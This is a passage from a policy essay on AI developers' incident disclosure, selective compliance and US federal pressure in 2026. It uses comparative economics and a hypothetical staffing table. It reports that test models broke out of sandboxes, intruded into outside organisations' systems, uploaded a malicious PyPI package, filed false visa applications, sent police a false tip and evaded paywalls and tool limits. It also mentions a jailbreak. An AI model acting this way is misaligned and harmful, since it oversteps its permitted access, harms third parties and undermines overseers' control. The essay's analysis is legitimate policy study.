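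Four predictions follow for a developer that fears a personalist executive. It will delay disclosure if it expects officials to be in a better mood later and thinks the fault will stay hidden until then. It will disclose more vaguely, because officials find it harder to act on a fault they can't connect to a particular model or victim. It will brief the executive privately instead of publishing, because the people most able to punish it then can't accuse it of concealment. And it will disclose after political events such as summits and signing ceremonies rather than just before them.

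A company may disclose a risk late because investigations take time, or leave out details because they can help attackers. It may also tell some parties before the public, as security researchers customarily do when they warn the owner of a faulty system first. Politics is a good explanation for delay or vagueness only if the company is slower or vaguer than it is when the government has little interest.

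The predictions also depend on what the executive wants. The table shows what a cautious developer would tell each audience under two different executives.

| Audience | Executive who punishes warnings | Executive who punishes faulty models |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fewer forecasts of catastrophe, but companies still admit faults they have fixed | Forecasts continue, but reports of particular faults come later and say less |
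| A regulator under statute | What the law requires and no more | What the law requires, with disputes over which events count |
| The executive's office | Very little | Private briefings that present the fault as minor |
| Outside evaluators | Access continues, but companies discourage alarming conclusions | Less access and more cuts before publication |

The Trump administration has given developers reason to fear both. In September 2026, Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". Three months earlier, his administration had restricted Anthropic's models after another company tested their safeguards.

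### A jailbreak in June and break-ins in July

That test result came from an Amazon report describing a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. After the controls took effect, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. It wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. Agency heads then approved the changes one after another until the models could return.

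Accounts differ on how Anthropic responded to the first warning. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. The article also linked the export controls to a separate concern that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, which would mean the jailbreak wasn't the only reason for them.

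Anthropic could not have avoided the controls by keeping quiet, because someone else had found the fault and reported it. Other developers could still learn from the episode that a written test result could lead to a company losing weeks of sales. If no developer can prevent every narrow failure in its safeguards, as Anthropic argued at the time, officials who act on test reports will tend to restrict the most thoroughly tested models.

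The government reacted very differently to worse news in July. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then admitted that its own models had got into three organisations' systems. These were actual intrusions, whereas the June finding concerned what someone might do with Fable. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House had said only that it was monitoring the situation, and Trump had said only that he was looking at controls.

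Critics in both parties blamed the industry's closeness to the president, according to The Jerusalem Post. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, complained of "too cozy a relationship" between companies and government staff. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said Trump thought the owners of AI companies were on his side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the political fund aligned with Trump. Donations can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also escaped new restrictions that summer despite having quarrelled with the government. Perhaps officials were more worried about a product on sale than about accidents in testing. A developer deciding in July whether to disclose an accident had no published rule to work that out from.

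### How Anthropic disclosed the summer incidents

Anthropic's handling of the July incidents gives a baseline for judging what it did in the autumn, when the victims included government agencies. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test). In all three incidents, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet.

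Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The chance of discovery was therefore low, and a company that cared only about penalties might have said nothing. OpenAI's earlier disclosure affected Anthropic's incentives in two ways unrelated to the president. It probably made admission easier, since the public had just heard something at least as bad from a competitor, and it made later discovery riskier, because people would ask why Anthropic had not looked.

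Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit evaluator, and disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which found no other case as severe. Using Claude made a search of this size practical, but it also meant that Anthropic was relying on one version of its product to check the behaviour of others.

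Anthropic was candid about its models' faults in the September report. It wrote that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In the incident that worried the company most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

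Anthropic responded cautiously to the same events in a later risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models, citing uncertainty after the disclosures, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". A company trying to avoid political attention could easily have kept the old rating.

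### False visa applications

According to the government, Anthropic discovered in late September that its models had also misused government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the State Department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

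Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday, October 8. On the Friday it published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
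- using services that shorten web addresses to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages.

According to the post, some cases involved federal, state and local government websites, the real-world impact was minimal, and Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

The complaint about delay concerns a private dinner between Amodei and Trump in late September. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump*, took the invitation as a sign of thawing relations. Amodei had been calling for safeguards that Trump rejected (CBS News, *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), so the thaw was fragile. Axios later reported that Amodei had not mentioned the incidents when he met the president. An official accused the company of concealment, and Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

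Whether Amodei concealed anything depends on what he knew at the dinner, which the public dates aren't precise enough to establish. The dinner took place shortly before Trump hosted AI leaders at the White House on September 29, and "late September" could mean before or after the dinner. If Amodei already knew, he had an obvious political reason to wait. Telling Trump that his company's software had been filing false papers with the State Department could have ended the reconciliation just before the companies and the government agreed on a voluntary safety pact.

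Anthropic's delay in disclosing the new cases doesn't look unusual. It told the State Department roughly one to two and a half weeks after discovering them. It had taken between nine days and nearly six weeks to publish the fourth cybersecurity incident, depending on when in August it discovered that incident. The new cases were less serious and may have needed less investigation, but the company was not clearly slower when the government was a victim. The first visa application went undiscovered for months because of poor monitoring, not because the company decided to keep quiet.

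The evidence for vagueness is stronger. In its post, Anthropic wrote that Claude had submitted "a sensitive form", but did not mention that the State Department had received 20 false visa applications. Anthropic said it named no one because it did not want to expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations had asked not to be named. The first reason is weak for a public form that worked as intended. The second is better, and it suggests that some of the vagueness may have come from the agencies. Anthropic had also withheld the victims' names in July, so this was its normal practice.

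The post appeared a day after the company briefed the State Department, so the private briefing did not replace publication. The briefing gave officials the first chance to describe the incidents, which they called "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". An official also gave the press the number of visa applications, so a company can't count on officials to keep a private briefing confidential.

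Of the four predictions, the one about timing after a political event fits best, but a single disclosure after a single dinner is weak evidence. Anthropic also released the news four days after Senator Moreno wrote to Amodei about the risks for investors, with a stock market listing approaching. If the company had timed the release for political convenience, it would probably have chosen a different week.

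### A reporting duty by announcement

In response, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told companies across the industry to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and work with the owners of affected systems. Its leaders said "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and warned that they would not tolerate delay.

A personalist executive can therefore want more disclosure, and a threat from such a leader may produce it faster than a legislature could. In the calculation above, the statement raised the expected penalty for concealment. But it did not specify a penalty or define an incident, and Curi and colleagues observe that it also did not explain how the government would enforce the demand. The word "immediately" leaves no obvious time to investigate, so a company that does so before reporting risks being accused of delay, but it could cause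 alarm over nothing if it reports at once.

The statement also made honesty riskier for developers. Anthropic had found and reported the incidents itself, and it received a public rebuke. The people asking for reports had power over the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, led the task force, and its co-chairs included the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates companies, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary whose department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Other developers could reasonably have concluded that they must report serious incidents but should search less hard for small ones.

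### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

CAISI might have been a safer place for developers to report bad news, since its staff are technical specialists in the Commerce Department and companies share models with it by agreement. But it has never been a regulator with its own statutory powers, and in 2026 it lost much of its distance from the president.

In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. In June, Hsiao (2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*) relayed an account from several people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the centre to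 stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The centre's reporting line changed in the autumn. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier.

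Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such policy to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Critics who fear softened findings assume that the president wants to protect AI companies. After June, a developer might equally fear that officials will exaggerate findings against a company that is out of favour. Either way, readers would find it harder to tell whether a result reflected the tests or the company's political standing.

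Defenders of the move say the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce. The argument for bringing the centre closer is serious, because a technical finding is of little use if the people deciding what to do about a model never hear it, and in June the centre's judgement that Anthropic's fixes were inadequate did affect the outcome. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

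None of these advantages requires the centre to stop publishing. The administration may have wanted to avoid telling attackers which models were most capable, but it could have done so by leaving out some details. Without public reports, Americans lost a government check on companies' own system cards. A developer's results also now reach the president's staff more directly, so telling the technical experts is now much the same as telling the executive. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, published its own report on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during the institute's cyber tests.

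### Duties the president does not control

State and European laws require disclosure to officials the president cannot dismiss. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers.

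California's definition of an incident covers only death or injury caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's files, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Twenty false visa applications almost certainly fall outside this definition, and the summer's intrusions, in which nobody was hurt, probably do too. Anthropic therefore seems to have disclosed more than the state required.

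SB 53 also guarantees the public less information than it guarantees the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain in general terms what they cut and why.

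New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in some respects. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it, and a first report on any serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public receives at most summaries of these reports. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code are law, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching them.

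These laws are useful against a personalist executive mainly because they set the deadline and the penalty in advance. A company can tell angry officials in Washington that the law required it to report. The executive can still try to remove the laws. The Trump administration asked Congress to curtail state regulation of AI, but the Senate overwhelmingly rejected the idea, according to The Jerusalem Post. A statute that covers only catastrophes also leaves companies to decide whether to report smaller failures that might warn of one.

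### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can find some of those smaller failures. Anthropic's first agreement with METR, to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, ran for eight weeks with an option to extend. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

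OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements make concealment riskier because more people know what the company knows. They may also help the company find incidents itself, as when Anthropic found its fourth while preparing files for METR. The executive has less influence over an evaluator like METR than over a government testing centre, because the president cannot dismiss the evaluator's staff or order it to stop publishing.

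An AI company decides which outside evaluators to let in and, when an agreement ends, whether to renew it. METR has no legal right to enter, unlike bank examiners. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could also matter when a critical report would upset a negotiation with the government. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether companies redact or delay reports for political reasons unless the evaluators say how much the company removed and how long it made them wait.

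### Disclosure by Chinese developers

To register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, Chinese developers normally have to pass a security assessment. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". Other risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy. Developers therefore have to give the state detailed evidence about what their models say, but the standard contains much less about whether a model could help design a weapon or escape its developer's control.

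Public disclosure about those dangers has been more limited, with exceptions. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model alongside a paper in the journal Nature in September 2025, and acknowledged that jailbreaks made the model considerably less safe. The paper's reviewers had asked for more information about safety, which prompted DeepSeek to disclose facts that neither the market nor the state had required. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of many companies' models for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

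This looks like the pattern that Piotroski and Wong described among state-controlled companies, where officials can learn what they want through internal channels. It can be explained without assuming that developers fear Xi Jinping. Few shareholders or courts demand public risk reports from Chinese developers, and several of these developers release their models' files openly, so outsiders can test the models without the developer's help. Outsiders have to take more on trust from an American developer that keeps its files private.

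### Politics or competition

Transparency scores allow a rough comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build models, what the models can do and how people use them. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, close to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, with 32, and Alibaba, with 26. Elon Musk's xAI, an American company, tied for last with 14. Scores varied much more among American developers than between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

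The leading companies differ more clearly in ratings of their safety practices. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. None of the three Chinese developers it rated got more than a D, but neither did Meta or xAI, which makes it hard to attribute low grades to China's political system.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the index changed its questions and added several secretive companies. The drop does not show that Trump's return to office that year made developers more secretive. One of the steepest falls, from 55 to 18, was at Mistral, a French developer that depends far less on the White House than its American competitors do. Developers were also most secretive about training data and computing power, which competitors would find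 most useful, whereas a company afraid of officials would have more reason to hide its safety test results.

The scores predate the export controls of June 2026 and the reporting demand of October, so they don't reflect the effect of either. Since then, the best-documented case of politics reducing public information about AI risk is CAISSI's silence, which people familiar with the matter attribute to an instruction from the administration. There is no comparable evidence that a developer removed a safety result from a system card because it feared the president.

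## Selective compliance

Selective compliance means meeting the demands the ruler cares about while neglecting legal duties the ruler does not enforce. For example, a developer can answer every question from the president's staff but neglect a duty under California law that nobody in the White House cares about. Selective compliance shows in how a company spends money and staff time, which may differ from what it says in public.

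Selective compliance differs from evasion, in which a company breaks a rule to save money and hides the breach, regardless of who is in power. A company that complies selectively may make little effort to hide its neglect, because it expects nobody to check. Over-compliance means doing more than is required, usually because the requirement is vague and the penalty is severe. The same company can over-comply with a leader's passing remark and neglect a statute.

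Selective compliance is hard to tell apart from reasonable prioritization, because no safety team can do everything at once. A good team starts with the work that prevents the most harm. If the ruler lost interest in a subject while the danger stayed the same, such a team would keep its plans rather than change them to suit the ruler.

### Deals and rules

The economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett distinguish rules from deals. Under a rule, the government treats a firm according to facts the rule specifies, such as the height of a building. Under a deal, the treatment depends on the firm itself, including whom its owners know and what they have paid. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) opens with the remark "For my friends, anything; for my enemies, the law," which it attributes to Oscar Benavides, president of Peru in the 1930s.

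*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compares two World Bank sources. In one, lawyers and other experts estimated how long a procedure, such as getting a construction permit, should take by law. In the other, firms reported how long it had taken them. The legal times were a poor guide to the times firms reported, and in Africa the two were virtually uncorrelated. Firms that notionally faced the same policy reported very different treatment, and times varied more among firms within a country than average times did between countries.

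The gap between law and practice also grew with the regulatory burden. When hardly anyone can fully comply with a permit law, officials have requirements they can waive. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues point out in *Doing business in a deals world* that people who measure regulation by reading statutes also assume that agencies carry out their checks before approving anything. A favoured firm that gets its permit in a week may have avoided both the wait and the inspection.

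A firm might put favour ahead of obedience because favour with the person who controls enforcement protects it against all penalties, whereas obeying a rule protects it against only one. This protection matters more when the rules are so broad that every firm is breaking at least one. Once a firm has it, spending money to obey a rule adds little protection.

The surveys cover countries with weak administrations, where a junior inspector may make the deal without the head of government ever hearing of it. American agencies are much more capable, so deals in the United States would have to come from officials who could apply a rule evenly but choose not to.

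### Worker deaths at connected Chinese companies

The best evidence that political favour affects safety comes from Chinese industry. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers listed companies in nine hazardous industries, including coal mining, chemicals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. The study starts in 2008 because China tightened its rules on reporting workplace deaths that year. The data include 1,332 deaths across 1,475 annual company records.

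The study counted a company as connected if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had once been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where the company was based, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. More than 90 percent of the executives who had held such posts came from city government. The study therefore concerns ties to local officials through executives who had already left office. It doesn't measure closeness to China's leader.

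Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 employees a year, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned. After adjusting for these differences and for industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang found that connected companies still had about 0.05 more deaths per 1,000 employees a year. Their death rate was two to three times as high as that of unconnected companies, depending on the sample.

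Fisman and Wang found almost the same figure when they compared each company with itself, which they could do because some companies gained or lost a connected executive during the six years. A company's death rate was higher in years that it began with a former official in a senior post.

Fisman and Wang searched Chinese newspapers for reports of major safety violations to learn whether inspectors were leaving connected companies alone. Among companies whose connections changed, they found no reports for connected companies in years without a death, while the rate for unconnected companies was 4.6 percent. Such reports are rare, however, and a difference this large could have arisen by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.11). Environmental authorities also fined these companies less often when they were connected (7.1 percent of years) than when they were not (17 percent; p = 0.02). In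 the full sample, where the unconnected companies are much smaller, there was no difference in fines.

Connected companies were apparently spared inspection before a fatal accident, but that protection seems to have ended once someone died. In years with a death, the press reported violations at about 16 percent of companies in both the connected and unconnected groups. Connected companies' shares fell about 8 percentage points further than others' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, and their executives were more likely to leave.

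Fisman and Wang could not assign executives to companies at random, so something other than connections may explain part of the pattern. Connected companies earned more than others, which suggests that the former officials running them were not just bad managers. Connected companies may have hidden some deaths, but that would make the true gap larger. Accidents that killed three or more people are harder to hide, and they too were more than three times as common at connected companies.

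### When promotion depended on safety

Fisman and Wang explain the deaths with a model of an inspector's choice. Inspecting a company costs the inspector a, which is higher for a connected company because its friends can make trouble. A death costs the inspector's career D. If a company skimps on safety, the chance of a fatal accident is p in each of two periods, and after an accident the company has to behave. The chance of a death over both periods is therefore p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). If r is the probability that the company skimps, inspecting is worthwhile only when

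r × p(2 − p) × D > a

Companies skimp up to the point where the inspector is indifferent, so

r = a / [p(2 − p)D]

Suppose that p is 0.1 and D is 100. An inspector who skips a company that is certain to skimp then loses 19 on average. If inspecting an unconnected company costs 5, the company will skimp with probability 5/19, or 26 percent. If inspecting a connected company costs 25, more than the 19 lost by skipping it, the inspector never goes there and the company always skimps.

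If the career penalty for a death doubles, the unconnected company's probability of skimping falls to 13 percent. The connected company becomes worth inspecting, so its probability falls from 100 to 66 percent. Inspectors also begin to catch some of the connected companies that still skimp, which prevents further deaths.

From 2004, China's central government gave each province a ceiling on workplace deaths. Provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which safety regulators and other local officials could not be promoted unless they met their targets. By 2014, 20 of 31 provinces had such a rule, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015). In provinces that adopted one during the study, the death rate fell by 86 percent at politically connected companies and by 30 percent at others. In the paper's regressions, the extra deaths associated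 with political connections almost disappeared under these rules.

Death rates were falling across China in those years, and provinces with more coal mining were more likely to adopt the rules, so the rules don't account for all of the 86 percent. Officials whose promotion depends on a low death count also have a reason to underreport deaths. But the gap still narrowed when companies were compared within the same province and year, so neither the national trend nor differences between provinces can explain the narrowing.

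Connected companies may instead have used their connections to avoid pollution fines. After the promotion rules came in, their rate of fines was about 15 percentage points below that of other companies, whereas before there had been little difference. The estimate is less certain when Fisman and Wang compare each company only with itself (p = 0.12). *Information Disclosure Mandates in Authoritarian Regimes*, a study of environmental reporting by listed Chinese companies, also found that connected companies responded to what officials wanted. They disclosed less than others until the central government signalled that it cared about the subject, and then they responded more strongly.

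A government can reduce selective compliance by holding officials responsible for the results of neglect. Beijing did this by setting targets for local officials who had been protecting companies. A personalist executive has no superior to set such a target, and can dismiss a regulator who meets one in a way that harms a favoured company.

### The order against "woke" AI

Four US federal measures show what the government rewards AI developers for doing. The oldest, a July 2025 executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes admitting uncertainty. The order's main example of a forbidden ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

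Purchasing agencies enforce the order through their contracts. If a model breaks the principles, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the developer for removing the model. The order doesn't apply to developers that sell nothing to the government, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. The wording is the same for every company that does sell to the government, but "neutral" is broad enough that an official could find a violation in almost any model by asking enough questions, so enforcement can come to depend on deals between officials and developers instead of on rules.

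The order rewards developers for testing their models for political slant and documenting the instructions they give them. A developer can comply by disclosing evaluations and specifications, some of which would be useful to a safety researcher. Work on truthfulness also has value beyond politics, since a model that admits uncertainty is safer to rely on. But the order does not reward developers for testing whether their models can help someone make a weapon.

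Any buyer may specify what it wants, and a government has good reason not to want software that lectures citizens. The order also does not regulate the private market. There is no public record of an agency cancelling a frontier developer's contract for political slant. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 arose from a dispute over military uses, so it isn't evidence of how agencies apply this order.

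### The push against state laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatens to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Until Congress overrides California's disclosure law or a judge strikes it down, the state's attorney general can enforce it against any large developer, including one the president favours.

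State laws are therefore a partial safeguard against selective compliance. The federal campaign against them weakens them even if the government never wins a case, because a company is less likely to build a costly compliance system for a law it doesn't expect to last. The company may also not want to be the one that publicly defends the law. However, no evidence has emerged that a developer has neglected its duties under California law because the federal government opposes them.

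The argument for one national standard is respectable, and companies that take safety seriously make it too. A developer that follows fifty sets of rules spends money on lawyers that it could spend on testing. But the effect of overriding state laws on the incentive to do safety work depends on what replaces them. A federal statute with similar duties would preserve that incentive, while a voluntary pledge to the president would leave developers with no duties that are independent of his favour.

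### The accord of September 29

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed such a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

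- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from breaking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

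The accord's design is sensible, and banks use a similar one, but the text is only 308 words long and came about through personal access. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House, who sat beside him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives met Trump. Microsoft and Amazon had representatives at the lunch but did not sign.

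The accord had no penalties and, at first, no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies agreed on with the White House task force in early December. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting.

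A company can meet nearly all of these deadlines by appointing people and publishing a plan. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the company sets the standards due in January itself. An executive who wants to show progress gets visible results by the new year. A slow investigation into why a model ignores its instructions might do more for safety than a board meeting, but it would not help the company meet any of the deadlines.

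No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and in a post quoted by ABC News' *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Officials would have to use their many other powers to enforce the accord. The leaders of the task force that oversees it had already threatened companies that were slow to report incidents, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

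The accord lacks the force of law, but it may still change what some companies do. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Anthropic and OpenAI now have outside evaluators working inside their companies, so they have little to add. An outside auditor could be a real improvement for Meta and xAI, which had poor safety ratings in 2025.

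### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The day after the signing, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). The commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, had begun the inquiry in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the commission demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

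The commission relies on an old law that bars nearly every company from unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that objects to a subpoena can make the commission justify it before a judge. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can seek an order that controls the company's conduct for many years. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

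Consumer law gives developers more reason to describe their safeguards accurately and protect their users than to reduce dangers to people who have never used the product. It can also discourage specific promises, since a company that has promised little is harder to accuse of deception. A developer worried about the investigation might improve its safeguards or only change how its website describes them.

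The same law could give the accord some force. If a signatory announced controls it did not have, the commission could treat the announcement as deceptive and punish the company. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that runs the voluntary scheme. The commission has fewer internal checks than before because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

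It is unclear whether the commission is treating companies differently according to their standing with Trump. The reported subpoenas went only to Anthropic and OpenAI, although Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. But the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI included break-ins at outside organisations, and people at other AI companies later received demands for testimony. OpenAI's president is one of Trump's large donors, which evidently did not keep the company out of the investigation.

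### Ordinary tools

There is a good case that none of this is unusual. Joe Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action", and Trump's accord likewise acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023, under a chair Biden had appointed. Presidents of both parties have used federal purchasing to pursue their policies and have fought states over who may regulate an industry.

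The record of the 2023 White House commitments suggests that companies comply unevenly even when nobody accuses the president of personalism. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang 2025) scored companies on what they had publicly shown. On average they earned about half the available points, and only 17 percent for the commitment to protect their model weights. Security is hard to score this way because companies have good reason not to describe their defences. Still, the scores show that uneven compliance with a White House pledge isn't enough to establish that companies are following one person's wishes.

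The situation in 2026 differs in how many of these tools the same few officials hold and how little they have published about when they will use them. A company considering breaking its promise to Biden in 2023 had not just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's model off the market. In June, Axios described the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention, which left companies to deal with personalities as much as policy. This is close to what Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett call a deal. These conditions give developers a reason to comply selectively, but no one has shown that they do.

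Researchers could look for selective compliance after January. It would be a good explanation if developers met the accord's deadlines but missed deadlines under state law, or if they moved staff from work on one danger to work on another when the president started talking about something else.

### Dividing a safety team's time

Suppose a safety team has 12 staff-months available. State law requires the company to look for and report serious incidents, and a thorough search would take 10 staff-months. The White House has asked for tests and briefings on a danger that worries the president, and these would take 8. These staffing figures are invented, but California can in fact seek up to $1 million for one violation.

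| | State legal duty | White House request |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-months needed | 10 | 8 |
| Chance of punishment if the team does nothing | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of punishment | $1 million | $100 million in lost sales |
| Expected cost of doing nothing | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Expected saving per staff-month | $5,000 | $1.25 million |

If each month of work reduces the risk equally, a company that cares only about money does everything the White House has asked and gives the remaining 4 months to the search the law requires. More enforcement would not change this, because a month spent on the search would save the company only $100,000 even if the state caught every violation. With a 5 percent chance of punishment, the company would put the search first only if the penalty exceeded $250 million or the chance of losing sales fell below 1 in 2,500. Lowering the chance that far would take firm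 limits on what officials can do to a company that disappoints them.

Real companies have other reasons to obey the law. Employees may refuse to ignore it, victims may sue, and a hidden incident may come out during a share sale. The White House may also be right about the danger. If the president's request concerns a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid, a team that cared only about the public might divide its time in the same way.

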